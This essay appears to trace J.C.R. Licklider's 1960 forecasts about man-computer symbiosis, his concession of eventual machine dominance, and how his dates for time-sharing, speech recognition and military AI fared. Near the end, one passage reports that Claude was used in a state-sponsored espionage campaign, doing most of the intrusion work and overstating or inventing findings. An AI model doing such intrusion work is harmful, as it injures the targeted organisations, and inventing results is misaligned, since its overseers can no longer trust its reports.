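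When Aspray and Norberg asked Licklider why he had promoted interactive computing so strongly, he mentioned a talk he had just heard about raising productivity by roughly 0.7 per cent a year, a rate at which productivity doubles in about a century. He said he had thought interactive computing would "double it or triple it, or multiply it by four or ten", and that he still felt that way. He gave no period for his own figures, and productivity in general is broader than one scientist's output, so they can be compared only loosely with the self-study.

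The 1957 figures allow most of Licklider's range. To double the overall speed, the computer would have to do its 85 per cent about 2.4 times faster; to triple it, 4.6 times; and to quadruple it, 8.5 times. On these assumptions, a tenfold gain is impossible however fast the computer is, because the person's 15 per cent alone takes longer than a tenth of the original time.

Licklider attributed his expectation to the four or five hours a day he had spent at a console, not to such a calculation. The equipment frustrated him, but he saw how fast it was improving, and he called himself "a true believer in my own propaganda". He also expected people with computers to take on problems they would otherwise have avoided, which the calculation leaves out. For work of the kind he measured, though, a computer that did only the chores could make a person at most 6.7 times faster. Any further gain would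 require the computer to help the person think faster or to do some of the thinking itself.

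## Why Licklider conceded eventual machine dominance

Licklider did not expect computers to do only the chores and leave the thinking to people for ever. In one paragraph near the start of the 1960 paper, he granted that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people. He spent the rest of the paper on the partnership and did not return to the point. Some later writers have read the paragraph as a prophecy, and others have credited him with the opposite view. His reasons matter because the paragraph is much weaker evidence of what an informed person expected in 1960 if he granted the point to keep colleagues happy than if he had thought it through.

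### The wording of the concession

Licklider began by calling the partnership "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems", but he was more cautious about what would succeed it. It seemed "entirely possible" to him that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people then thought only a brain could perform. After listing programs that proved theorems, played chess and recognised patterns, he offered to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration [thinking] to machines alone". Neither statement shows how probable he thought that outcome was.

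Licklider's concession was also limited. He suggested that machines would outdo the brain in "most" functions, but did not name the exceptions. This was a claim about performance, so he took no position on whether such machines would understand or want anything. His forecast concerned who would do the thinking in complex technological systems, such as an air-defence network, and did not cover much of human life outside them.

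Licklider did not limit the kind of machine, however. He wrote of "electronic or chemical 'machines'", and the quotation marks around the noun suggest that he had in mind devices his readers might hesitate to call machines, since a chemical device that could think would be something like a manufactured brain.

Licklider gave his reason in the same sentence as the concession. It seemed "worthwhile to avoid argument with (other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". By writing "(other)", he counted himself among the enthusiasts. The word appears in the original journal article, so no later editor added it. It may be partly a joke, since he was about to spend several pages promoting a different line of research, but a sceptic would have had no reason to include it.

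His next sentence begins "There will nevertheless be a fairly long interim", with no "probably" or "possible". He was surer of the interim than of the machine dominance that was supposed to end it. But an interim has to be followed by something, so by using the word he committed himself to somewhat more than he had with "entirely possible".

### Evidence that he believed it

The most direct evidence that Licklider meant his concession comes from a 1988 interview with Aspray and Norberg. He named seven people he had talked to about interactive computing before he went to ARPA, including McCarthy, Fredkin and Sutherland, and said they shared his view. When asked about any disagreement, he said some of them were mainly interested in artificial intelligence, whereas he had expected an "interval between man's thinking about himself and machines taking over". He did not know how long the interval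 would be, but it had looked considerable, and during it working with the computer would be "of the essence".

"Thinking about himself" makes little sense here and is probably a slip, or a typist's mishearing, for "thinking by himself". If so, Licklider was describing people thinking alone, then thinking with computers, then machines taking over, the same order he gave in 1960.

Licklider, not his interviewers, brought up machines taking over, to explain how he had differed from his friends. The paper was by then 28 years old and he had little reason to be diplomatic about it, so his answer is fairly persuasive. But he was recalling his opinions in old age, and his memory for detail was uneven. In the same conversation he could not date the paper, and he thought BBN's time-sharing system was "probably 1960", two years before its public demonstration. He may have been remembering what he had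 published, with "interim" turned into "interval", rather than what he had privately thought. "Taking over" is also stronger than anything he wrote in 1960, and he did not explain what he meant by it.

Licklider's discussion of programming languages in the 1960 paper is better evidence of what he expected from machines than his concession, which he made to avoid an argument. He wrote there that computers would eventually work out and streamline their own ways of reaching a goal they were given, and he called this "clear", a much stronger word than "possible". The prediction is narrower than the concession, because he assumed that people would still state the goals and that the programs would work within strategies laid down in advance. But he still expected machines to do some of the work that the paper otherwise gives to people, such as thinking of procedures.

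He had also seen forecasts shorten in his own specialty. Two or three years before he wrote, speech specialists had expected to wait ten or fifteen years for a machine that could recognise a sizeable vocabulary, because they thought they first had to learn much more about the acoustics, phonetics and psychology of speech. By 1960 some of them expected it in about five years, both because computers would help them learn these things faster and because "not a few workers" now felt that a sophisticated program could recognise speech well without much knowledge of how speech works.

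If those workers were right, a machine could match a human ability before anyone understood it, and the slow progress of psychology would not hold machines back. Licklider, who had studied speech since the war, reported this opinion without objecting to it. He did not quite endorse it, since he said the optimism was found only "in some quarters", but he plainly did not think machines had to wait for a finished science of the mind.

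### Keeping the peace with colleagues

Licklider's stated reason was that he wanted to avoid an argument with "other enthusiasts" for artificial intelligence, some of whom belonged to his own group at BBN. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had brought in McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, as consultants, along with several MIT graduate students. McCarthy and Minsky had helped organise the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. Two of the students, Bertram Raphael and Daniel Bobrow, later wrote their doctoral dissertations on artificial intelligence.

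As Licklider remembered it, Minsky and McCarthy tended to see interaction between people and computers as "a neat and convenient thing" that made it possible to write artificial intelligence programs. The author of such a program was guessing which rules of thumb would work and needed to try one, watch what happened and change it, which was painfully slow under batch processing. Licklider, by contrast, saw working with the computer as the main thing, for as long as the interval before machine dominance lasted.

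The two sides therefore disagreed about what mattered in the next few years but apparently not about the eventual outcome, which made the concession sensible. If Licklider had claimed that people would always be needed, his colleagues would have had to answer him, and readers might have taken the paper as an attack on artificial intelligence. By conceding the distant future, he kept the discussion on the near future, about which he had something new to propose.

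This explanation relies heavily on Licklider's account of what McCarthy and Minsky thought. McCarthy's behaviour does not fit it perfectly, since Licklider gave him most of the credit for getting time-sharing started. Licklider also had a copy of a memo in which Minsky scolded his MIT colleagues for letting BBN demonstrate a time-sharing system before they did. Minsky may have wanted the system only for his own programs, but he evidently cared a good deal about getting it.

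The timing is also uncertain, because a truce with the two men makes most sense if they were already advising BBN by January 1960, and Licklider did not say when they began. He cited neither in the paper. His evidence of what machines could do came from work by others, including Newell, Simon and Shaw, Gelernter at IBM, and Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at Lincoln Laboratory. Farley and Clark had simulated self-organising systems on a computer in 1954, and Licklider remembered both as sharing his excitement about interactive computing. The enthusiasts for artificial intelligence and for interaction were largely the same people, so it is hard to identify an opposing party with whom he needed a truce.

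Licklider did not usually avoid arguments when he thought something was in his way. The only contract he inherited at ARPA was with the System Development Corporation, which had one of four SAGE computers that the Air Force no longer wanted. He "hated to see it sit there being used as an old batch processor". He cut the company's funding a little, paid a small firm of Fredkin's to spread the Cambridge way of thinking among its staff, and backed one of its programmers, Jules Schwartz, who turned the machine into a time-sharing system. Licklider admitted that this was "cheating a little bit", because the company's people had every right to a vision of their own. He picked this quarrel because batch processing made the partnership impossible. The artificial intelligence researchers wanted the same kind of computer as he did, so he had no need to quarrel with them.

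### What the concession cost

Licklider could concede that machines would eventually dominate without giving up anything he wanted soon, because artificial intelligence and human-computer partnership had the same immediate needs. An artificial intelligence researcher and a scientist plotting graphs both needed time-sharing, more memory, better languages and a way to see results at once. ARPA would have to pay for the same equipment first, whichever kind of work turned out to matter more.

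Licklider's spending at ARPA fits this. Project MAC at MIT was his first big contract there, and he told Aspray and Norberg that he gave MIT a lot of freedom to choose its projects but required some things. "It was clear that there's got to be artificial intelligence," he said, listing time-sharing and interactive graphics as well. He would also have been very unhappy if the project had not included Cyrus Levinthal, who was using the computer to model protein molecules. Levinthal's work was a good example of a scientist and a computer thinking together, and Licklider wanted it alongside research meant to eventually produce machines that could think without people.

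Licklider recalled that Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research would fund artificial intelligence, but that most other officials were afraid to because they could not have defended the decision. An official who privately thought the subject hopeless would therefore have had an easy excuse not to fund it.

Licklider also saw single projects that served both purposes. One was a program that would simulate a Morse code operator, so that a computer could join human operators on a radio network. Academics were interested because the program had to imitate an operator's planning as well as his hearing. The military wanted a program that worked, whether or not it advanced the theory. Licklider thought both would be happy with "exactly the same project if it has both facets". At BBN, Thomas Marill had a contract to develop semantic networks, which store facts as links between concepts. Artificial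 intelligence researchers wanted programs to reason with these networks, while Licklider, who was then working on libraries, wanted scholars to be able to ask them questions.

The funding shows that Licklider did not treat artificial intelligence as a rival to be denied money, which makes it less likely that his concession was mere politeness. It does not show that he expected machines to dominate, because someone who thought computers would always be assistants could have funded the same research to get better assistants. The evidence also dates from 1962 and later, so it cannot show what he thought when he wrote the paragraph.

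The concession also had some financial cost, since any money Licklider spent on programs meant to think for themselves was unavailable for displays. ARPA gave him roughly $14 million, of which the System Development Corporation's contract took seven or nine million (he recalled both figures), leaving between five and seven million for everything else. He hoped to support about ten laboratories. He thought $300,000 was the least that would do any good at one, and he wanted at least one to have well over a million. Ten laboratories would therefore have cost at least about $3.7 million, even if all but the largest received only the minimum.

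The concession also raised the question of why ARPA should build a partnership that machines would one day make pointless. Sutherland more or less asked this with his example of the mathematical laboratory. Licklider had chosen Sutherland to succeed him and described him as "a true believer in the things I was a believer in", so even someone who shared his enthusiasm for interactive computing could conclude that it would lose its purpose. The defence against this objection depends entirely on the word "distant". A partnership that will be useful for decades is worth building even if it will not be useful for ever, but if machine dominance were only a few years away, Licklider would have conceded most of his case.

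### Licklider as a modeller of the brain

Licklider's scientific work gave him another reason not to object to the idea of thinking machines. He had treated hearing as a computation since at least 1951, and he kept a large room of analogue computers at MIT because, he told Aspray and Norberg, he "was modeling brain stuff". In doing this work, he assumed that something other than a brain could do at least part of what a brain does.

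In 1960 Licklider extended this way of thinking from perception to purpose. Paraphrasing Wiener, he described travellers to Los Angeles as constantly reducing "the amount by which they are not yet in the smog". The joke implies that pursuing a goal means repeatedly measuring the distance to it and reducing that distance. Newell, Simon and Shaw had built the General Problem Solver on nearly the same principle. If one description covers both the traveller and the program, then having goals does not by itself make people impossible for machines to match. The program was much worse than people at pursuing goals, but programs improve over time.

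However, he did not make this argument in the paper. His evidence for the concession was the list of programs, and a reader with no theory of the brain could have drawn the same conclusion from it. His own model was of pitch perception, which is very different from forming a hypothesis or judging whether a result matters. He also called the differences between people and computers "genotypic", a term from genetics, where an organism's genotype is its inherited make-up as opposed to its visible traits. He presumably meant that the differences went deeper than the particular machines of the day, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the expectation that machines would overcome them.

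Modelling the brain had also shown Licklider how far machines had to go. When he tried the same model on both, the LGP-30 was about 6.5 million times slower than his analogue computer. He and his BBN colleagues later estimated that computers improved twofold every two years for the same money, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 45 years. This is a rough guide, because the LGP-30 was the cheapest computer they could find and much faster ones already existed. But the model covered only one small part of hearing. With that experience, he could easily have believed both that a machine would one day do what a brain does and that the day was far off.

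Brain modelling therefore explains why Licklider saw nothing absurd in machine dominance, but it does less to explain why he conceded the point in the paper. He dealt with it in a paragraph because he did not want to be drawn into an argument.

### His later writings

Licklider's next long statement about the future was *Libraries of the Future* (1965), which came out of BBN's library project. The Council on Library Resources paid for the work, and its head, Verner Clapp, was at first very suspicious of computers. Licklider had already left for ARPA when the final report was due, and he told Aspray and Norberg that he dictated much of it beside a swimming pool in Las Vegas during a conference. Clapp liked the report so much that he persuaded MIT Press to publish it.

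In the book, Licklider looked ahead to the year 2000 and described a reader whose role was like that of an executive or a commander. The reader would tell the system which operations to perform on which parts of the store of knowledge, see whether the result made sense, and decide what to do next. This is the partnership of 1960 with a larger memory, and the person still sets the direction and the standard for judging results. It is consistent with his concession that machines would eventually dominate, because he had allowed in 1960 that the interim might last for centuries. But someone who read only the book would not guess that he expected machines to overtake people.

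The 1968 paper with Taylor is even more cheerful. Licklider and Taylor imagined each user having a set of programs called an OLIVER, named after Oliver Selfridge, whose pattern-recognition work Licklider had cited in 1960. It would act for the user in minor matters and shield him from a demanding world. Near the end they came as close as Licklider did in any of these works to asking what would be left for people to do. They suggested that unemployment would disappear for ever because the world's whole population would be needed to keep adapting the network's programs to each new generation of computers. They were joking, but the joke depends on people still having to correct the machines, so it would make no sense in a world where machines did most thinking better than people.

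In his 1979 essay *Computers and Government*, Licklider argued that giving citizens access to computing power was essential if most of them were to be informed about government and involved in it.

Licklider's silence about machine dominance in these works is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since a plan for libraries or an argument about access to computers does not require an opinion about the distant future of thinking. The 1988 interview is evidence that he had not. He seems to have dropped the subject without ever retracting his forecast. His silence still had a considerable effect on his reputation, because the works that made him famous outside computing, especially among people interested in the origins of the internet, describe people and computers working together without suggesting that the partnership would end.

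### How later writers have read him

In the body of his 1960 paper, Licklider conceded that machines would eventually dominate, but he left this out of the summary at its head. In the summary he wrote that "men will set the goals", without the qualification he gave in the body, "of course, at least in the early years". Someone who read only the summary would reasonably conclude that he expected the division of labour to be permanent. Popular accounts often state that, unlike many researchers in artificial intelligence, he never thought computers would replace people, and they tend to support this with the line from the summary.

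Licklider conceded that machines would eventually outdo people, but he did not write that they would replace them. He used the word "replacement" for automation that had already happened, in systems where operators did the leftover jobs. People can keep doing what machines do better, as they still play chess. But Licklider did not expect people always to be needed for the main intellectual advances. He assigned those to people and computers together only for the interim.

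Thierry Bardini, by contrast, may overstate Licklider's forecast. In *Bootstrapping* (2000), a history of Engelbart's work, he takes Licklider to have foreseen a stage in human evolution when machine thinking would surpass human direction and become independent of it. That machine thinking would surpass human direction is a fair reading of Licklider's phrase "machines alone", but independence from it goes somewhat further than Licklider did. His phrase "at least in the early years" implies that machines might one day set goals, but he did not say that they would.

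The evolutionary part of Bardini's reading has the least support. Licklider said that a "paradigm for complex technological systems", or a way of designing equipment, would be superseded. He used biological language, including the fig tree, symbiosis and genotypic differences, and presented the relations between people and machines in a rough order of succession. But he did not describe machines as descendants of humanity or suggest that the species would develop into something else. In the 1960 paper, engineering changes while people remain slow, flexible and prone to error. Bardini's reading fits better with Engelbart, who thought that people and their tools would develop together.

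The concession also counts against Kita's view that the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" expressed opposition to automation. An opponent of automation is unlikely to have volunteered, in the paper introducing his alternative, that machines would one day dominate thinking.

### What he left out

Licklider did not discuss in the paper what people would do once machines dominated thinking, including whether they would keep doing science for pleasure, check the machines' work, live on what the machines produced or do something else. He also did not say who would control machines that thought better than their owners, which is surprising because the paper's main example is directing a battle. A commander who keeps the final decision because his judgement is better loses that reason once the machine's judgement is better. Licklider did not consider whether the commander should keep the final decision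 anyway.

He did not say whether the outcome would be good, either. He was writing eight pages for engineers in a human factors journal, and he could fairly have said that the question belonged elsewhere. But the question was familiar in his circle. Wiener, whose weekly discussions he had faithfully attended, had warned in his 1950 book for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, about what automatic machines could do to the people whose work they took over.

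Licklider made only one value judgement, that the years of the interim should be intellectually the most creative and exciting "in the history of mankind". If that history includes the years after the interim, he was predicting that the best period for human thought would end when machines no longer needed human help. But he may have meant the best period so far, and he turned to the defects of batch processing without clarifying.

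## The length of the interim and the 1980 estimate

Licklider placed machine dominance in the "distant future", but the only date he gave for thinking machines was 1980, twenty years away. He attributed the date to a multidisciplinary study group on the Air Force's future research problems, which estimated that artificial intelligence would not enable "machines alone to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance" before then. He did not name the group, and its report is not among the 27 works in his reference list.

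### The study group

The group was very probably a committee for which Licklider himself had spoken. Kita found the text of his November 1958 talk, which opens with the President's golden button, among Licklider's papers. Licklider gave the talk for the committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems, as part of the oral report of a National Academy of Sciences study for the Air Research and Development Command. He argued that artificial intelligence would take 10 to 20 years to reach the point in question, which he described in the words he used again in 1960. Kita takes the two estimates to be the same.

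The study also fits Licklider's description of a multidisciplinary group. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn 1988), an official history of Air Force forecasting, describes meetings at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summers of 1957 and 1958. General Thomas Power, who led the command, had pressed for a new long-range forecast, and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán directed it. The study brought together hundreds of academic scientists. According to the encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, Licklider took part in both summers.

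Licklider sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board for several years and, according to Fano, chaired a special committee on human factors. That committee could be another source, since it may also have discussed when machines would think, but the matching wording makes the 1958 study more likely.

The figures match less closely. Ten to twenty years from November 1958 is 1968 to 1978, but the 1960 paper gives only 1980. Licklider may have taken the far end of the range and rounded it up, or the committee's written report may have contained a different figure. The encyclopedia entry quotes the same passage but gives the period only as "many years", so it does not settle the question.

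The choice of 1980 matters because the earliest date in the estimate, 1968, would have damaged Licklider's case. If machines could do much military thinking by then, and the partnership took five years to build, people would have had about three years to use it. Readers of the 1960 paper could not know that the estimate had included so early a date.

The reader also could not know how close Licklider was to the group. He presented the estimate as the finding of others, but he had been the group's spokesman, and by 1958 the committee was already using the phrase "man-computer symbiosis". A committee on the roles of men was also unlikely to conclude that men would soon have no role. The estimate may still have been the group's honest opinion, but it is not independent support for Licklider's view.

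Licklider did not explain how the group reached its date. Gorn writes that the Air Force's long-range studies looked one to three decades ahead, so twenty years was the middle of their range. The 1958 meeting also focused heavily on the military uses of space. The date may therefore reflect the studies' time frame more than any analysis of artificial intelligence.

### Five years to build, fifteen to use

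Licklider allowed "say, five years" to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, which takes the forecast from 1960 to 1980. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". If the partnership were ready in 1965, the interim would end in 1975 on the shorter figure and 2465 on the longer one.

The calculation treats two events as one. The study group estimated when machines would do "much" thinking of military significance, but the interim ends when people and computers together no longer make the main intellectual advances. Machines could plan air raids by themselves for decades while scientists still needed to work with computers to make discoveries. The 1980 date therefore makes more sense as the earliest the interim might end than as an estimate of when it would, which would also explain how Licklider could call the end distant.

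The five years Licklider allowed for developing the partnership were optimistic even by the paper's own standards. Five years was also his hopeful estimate for the 2,000-word speech recogniser alone, and he did not expect the "thinking center" until 1970 to 1975. On his shortest estimate for the interim, machines might have taken over in the year the center opened.

The range is also very lopsided, since 15 years could be 5 years too long or 485 years too short. Licklider evidently thought the study group's date was much more likely to be too early than too late, or at least that it could be too early by far more. He did not say which length he considered likely, and "10 or 500" may have been a joke about how little anyone knew.

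Read literally, Licklider's range means that the interim would last at least 10 years and at most 500. The forecast would have been wrong if machines had taken over most thinking before 1975. Now, only a finding that the partnership never made the main intellectual advances could refute it before 2465. Licklider was right that the interim would last at least ten years, but so was anyone else who thought that machines would not dominate thinking soon.

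Licklider's range would be more informative if he had attached probabilities to it. The table shows two ways to do so, neither of them his. One assumes the interim is equally likely to end in any year from year 10 to year 500. The other assumes every doubling of its length is equally likely, so the interim is as likely to last 10 to 20 years as 100 to 200.

| Assumption | Chance of ending by 1980 | Chance of ending by 2026 | Even chance of having ended by |
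|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 2220 |
| Every doubling equally likely | 10 per cent | 46 per cent | 2036 |

A reader in 1960 could have accepted Licklider's range and expected the interim to end either within a lifetime or after several centuries. In both cases 1980 was an unlikely end date, although Licklider had started from it.

### Doubling every two years

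Licklider later had a better tool for this kind of forecast, BBN's estimate that the value for money of computer hardware doubled every two years. He probably had not used it to estimate the interim, because when he described it to Aspray and Norberg in 1988, he associated it with the library project, which began after the 1960 paper.

He drew a practical rule from it: eight years allows four doublings, so a researcher whose work is meant for use in eight years should buy a machine 16 times as good as the eventual user could afford today. In the late 1960s Larry Roberts, who later ran the ARPA computing office, plotted the capabilities of many computers against their announcement dates. As Licklider remembered it, performance grew by a factor of 1.4 a year within one technology, which is close to doubling every two years, and by 1.56 a year for the best machines of any kind.

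Doubling every two years gives an improvement of about 1,000 times between 1960 and 1980, and Roberts's faster rate gives about 7,300 times. Neither figure shows when machines would think, because nobody knew how much computing thought requires. But the trend makes the longer end of Licklider's range hard to defend, because over 500 years even the slower rate would multiply computing power by a number with 76 digits. Anyone who expected the interim to last that long had to believe either that the trend would stop or that thinking needed something faster hardware could not supply.

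The same trend limited the usefulness of time-sharing. If 30 people had to share a computer to make it affordable in 1960, one person could have afforded the same machine about ten years later. Licklider noticed this early. In a 1962 paper that Kita quotes, he wrote that it was "no longer wholly uneconomic" for one person to think in real time with a medium-sized computer.

### Time-sharing and the thinking center

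Licklider gave no date for time-sharing, but the partnership depended on it, so it had to be ready by about 1965. Several systems met that date. According to Kita, BBN's system served two users through teletypewriters at first and five later, and the firm started a commercial service in 1963. Systems at Berkeley and, as Licklider recalled, the System Development Corporation were running by the time he left ARPA in 1964.

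This forecast succeeded as much because of Licklider's budget as because of his foresight. Eight of the first nine organisations that his office funded in 1963 were working on time-sharing. He told Aspray and Norberg that two years was too short to do anything significant, so he had to "buy into things" that others had started, such as the system that Fernando Corbató was already building at MIT with Navy money.

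The partnership also needed more than time-sharing. In 1963 Sutherland wrote Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen, which was close to what Licklider wanted from a shared writing surface. It ran on the TX-2 at Lincoln Laboratory, whose designers had used its interrupt system to improve the displays rather than to serve many users at once. Time-shared machines still could not support such displays, so a scientist in 1965 could rarely have both cheap access to a computer and a good way of working with one.

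While he was at ARPA, Licklider did little about the network meant to connect his thinking centers. In June 1988 he told James Pelkey (*Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider*, 2016) that making time-sharing work had taken all his contractors' effort. They half-jokingly called the network the "Intergalactic Network", and he thought nobody was really dedicated to building one until 1967 or 1968.

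The Arpanet, ARPA's network, connected its first four sites at the end of 1969, but the software that let their computers communicate took until the end of 1971. When Licklider returned to ARPA in 1974, he found the network "quite well established" and large enough for serious use. He recalled that it soon carried as much traffic as AUTODIN, the military's own message network, and delivered messages in about two seconds, compared with two hours to two days for AUTODIN. The communication lines he had forecast therefore arrived on time, though the office he had founded again paid for them.

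The library that each center was to include did not materialize. Memory was no longer the only obstacle, since Licklider remembered IBM delivering a trillion-bit store in about 1967, although he was unsure of the date. People also had to enter the literature and write programs to find and use it. Even in 1988 he complained to Pelkey that the network offered little support for anything except text, and that sending a colleague one of his graphical programs was "prohibitively difficult". By then the Arpanet had become so slow that he found it not worth using.

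Licklider thought such systems took so long because building the hardware and software was very slow. Six or eight people could dream up an impressive system in an evening and communicate the vision at once, and he said that in the early 1960s he had not understood how much longer it took to build one. He learned this partly at MIT. He had hoped to push the network when he became director of Project MAC, but the project's large time-sharing system, Multics, was behind schedule, and he had to spend most of his effort on finishing it.

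### Speech recognition

Licklider's forecast for speech was the most specific in the paper, and it was wrong. The 2,000-word machine was due in about 1965, but the specialists had specified that the speaker would have to talk clearly, as if dictating, and without an unusual accent.

In 1971, six years after the machine was due, ARPA started a five-year programme with a target vocabulary of only 1,000 words. Licklider was on the study group that proposed it. The programme's most successful system, Harpy, finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976, recognised connected sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words. But it accepted only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar, and it took far longer to process them than the speaker took to say them, so it would not have been much use for the real-time conversation Licklider wanted.

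Licklider told Pelkey that the "smallest and simplest and technically least ambitious" entry usually wins a competition, because it is the only one that people finish and debug. He gave speech understanding as an example, and may have had Harpy in mind.

In the mid-1980s IBM built systems with vocabularies well above 2,000 words, but users had to pause between words. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a program for personal computers that took continuous dictation, with a vocabulary of many thousands of words. The forecast was about 20 years too early if systems that require pauses count, and about 30 years too early if they don't.

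The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy judged it much more harshly. In *Licklider 1960* (2023), he wrote that speech recognition took 62 years instead of 5 to become good enough for casual use. That puts its arrival in 2022, when OpenAI released its Whisper model. But Licklider's specialists had promised only a limited vocabulary from a careful speaker, and machines met that standard decades before Whisper.

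Some of the reasoning behind the forecast was better than the date. As some of the specialists had expected, the systems that eventually succeeded used little knowledge of how speech works and relied on statistical patterns in recorded speech. Their builders needed far more recordings and computing power than anyone had in 1960, and the forecasters had not allowed for the time needed to get them.

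### What happened to 1980

Machines alone were doing little military thinking in 1980. Official opinion had long been cautious. In November 1961 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, reported to ARPA on computers in military command. According to Kita, the report said that current estimates of what computers could do were commonly too high, and concluded that a commander's staff must remain the main processors of information. In 1964 Licklider promised only that artificial intelligence would deal with some problems basic to command.

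*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) dates the same agency's "quest for machine intelligence" to 1983–1993, when it was called DARPA. The agency would not have begun this quest three years after the 1980 estimate if it thought machine intelligence had already been achieved.

Karpathy wrote that the 1980 estimate "evokes a snicker today", and that "20 years away" seems to be a code for having no idea. He was not sure machines had met the standard even by December 2023. He wrote that computers did a great deal to show commanders what was happening, but as far as he knew, people still made the decisions of military significance. But he thought Licklider had been right that people would use computers to extend their own thinking for a long time.

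Karpathy's judgement is limited because he is a computer scientist with no special knowledge of military systems, and because he looked at who makes the decisions, while the study group had asked what machines could do. Commanders may keep a decision because the law or their superiors require it, even if a machine could make it just as well. In 2012 the US Defense Department adopted a policy that weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which would keep people involved however good the machines became.

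The tasks Licklider mentioned in his 1958 talk help clarify what the group meant by military significance. According to Kita, they included planning, battle control, processing intelligence data and assessing battles. Machines have since done parts of this work without help. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, a program flying a simulated F-16 beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five dogfights, but skilled control of one aircraft involves much less than directing a battle.

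A stronger case comes from espionage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. People intervened at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. Anthropic had an interest in how its model appeared, but it also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them.

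Whether this meets the study group's standard depends on how strictly "alone" is read. The model did "much" of the problem solving, and stealing a rival government's secrets certainly has military significance. But people chose the targets and approved the important steps, so they kept what Licklider, describing older man-machine systems, called the initiative and the criterion. If this still counts as machines alone, the 1980 estimate was about 45 years early. If not, the estimate was even further off, and the 500 years Licklider allowed leave room for a much later date.

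## How stable the partnership was expected to be

Licklider gave a range of 10 to 500 years for the partnership, but he never directly addressed what would end it or whether the division of labour would hold until then. In the 1960 paper he made a few scattered, unconnected remarks that bear on these questions. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", that the computer would have a secondary status in some tasks, that computers were improving "almost daily", and that certain differences between people and computers were deep. Any further conclusion about how long the arrangement could last is inference.

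### The "early years"

Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations, "of course, at least in the early years". He did not describe what would come after those years.

Licklider attached the time limit only to goals and motivations. The next sentences, which say that people will formulate hypotheses, ask questions and think of procedures, have no limit. Read literally, this means people would stop setting goals before they stopped thinking of procedures. That is hard to believe, and it conflicts with his forecast later in the paper that computers would work out their own procedures for reaching goals people had stated. He probably meant the limit to cover the whole list of human jobs and mentioned it once, at the top.

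It is also unclear what Licklider counted as a goal. The General Problem Solver, which he cited, already set intermediate goals. When it could not yet apply the operation it had chosen, it made removing the obstacle a new goal. If he meant only goals like these, the early years were nearly over when he wrote. But setting the goals could also mean deciding what the whole undertaking is for, as the Air Force did when it decided that it wanted to stop bombers. A machine that did this would need something in place of a motive. Licklider put motivations under the same limit as goals, but he did not explain where a machine would get them.

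He also did not make clear when the early years began. If he was counting from the start of the partnership, people might stop setting goals while it was still going on. They could then be left to handle improbable situations and fill gaps where the computer had no routine. Operators in humanly extended machines had those same duties, so the partnership could become such a system well before machines dominated thinking. Licklider did not consider this possibility, although he had seen engineers end up with such a system when they tried to automate air defence and fell short.

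### Diagnosis and pattern matching

Licklider expected the computer to do as much diagnosis, pattern matching and recognition of relevant material as it "profitably" could. He set no fixed limit, so by his rule the computer would take on more of this work whenever a better program made that worthwhile. He described the computer's status in these tasks as secondary and did not say how long that would last, although he had warned earlier that rapid improvement made it hazardous to generalise about computers. He had added that it was perhaps equally hazardous to generalise about people.

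Licklider's own experience of recognising patterns gave evidence both for and against a lasting human advantage over machines. At MIT, he and two colleagues worked on what he called auditory radar, in which a person listened to radar signals. The military flew them around to try it, and he told Aspray and Norberg that they could count the blades in a jet engine and tell when something was going wrong with it. No computer of the time could have done that. But at Lincoln Laboratory he had also wanted electronics that separated signals from noise better than the eye could, even though they could not take account of the more sophisticated relationships in a signal.

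According to Kita, Minsky remembered a "wonderful machine" that Licklider built in the early 1950s, which could pick out the word "watermelon" in any sentence, whoever said it. The story is a friend's recollection, and recognising one word is much less than recognising a vocabulary of 2,000. Still, someone who had built such a machine was unlikely to think that only humans would ever be able to recognise patterns.

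Licklider had been more open about this in his unpublished 1957 manuscript. Kita quotes him as seeing "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to what at first appeared to be its zone. The manuscript lists four steps towards building the system he wanted, including artificial intelligence and a study of creative thinking. He expected research on human thought and research on thinking machines to help each other.

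Licklider therefore wanted the computer to acquire some human abilities as part of the partnership from the start. Research that improves the computer in this way has no obvious stopping point. Each new ability makes the computer easier to work with and leaves slightly less that only a person can do. Licklider's phrase applied to both sides, so people might also move into the machine's zone, but he gave no example of a task that would pass from the computer to the person.

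### Goals and steps

The same difficulty appears in Licklider's treatment of language. He noticed that people give computers lists of steps but give each other goals, with a reason for the job and a criterion for knowing when it is done. A scientist could ask an assistant to plot some results so he could see whether they agreed, but for a 1960 computer, someone had to write out which numbers to fetch, how to scale them, where to put each point and what to do if a value was missing.

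People and computers had already adapted to each other somewhat. Licklider found it reassuring that FORTRAN, an early programming language, let scientists write something like ordinary formulas, which a program translated into machine instructions. He thought people had done the adapting with ALGOL, another such language, by adopting standard forms of expression that were easy to translate. But he wanted a different principle for cooperation in real time, since a FORTRAN program is still a list of steps, even if it is easier to write than machine instructions.

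Licklider saw two ways to let people give computers goals, one of which was to develop problem-solving, "hill-climbing" and self-organising programs. A hill-climbing program makes a small change to its current answer, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats until no small change helps. A self-organising program changes its own structure based on how well it has done. In both cases the program finds the steps to meet a measure of success that a person supplies.

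The other way, which Licklider thought simpler, was to let the person call up subroutines (short ready-made programs) by name. With Fredkin's trie memory, a scientist could enter "matrix multiplication" to retrieve the program for multiplying matrices, and could use one retrieved item to look up another. Licklider supposed that researchers had neglected this approach because the resulting language would have been of little value on existing computers.

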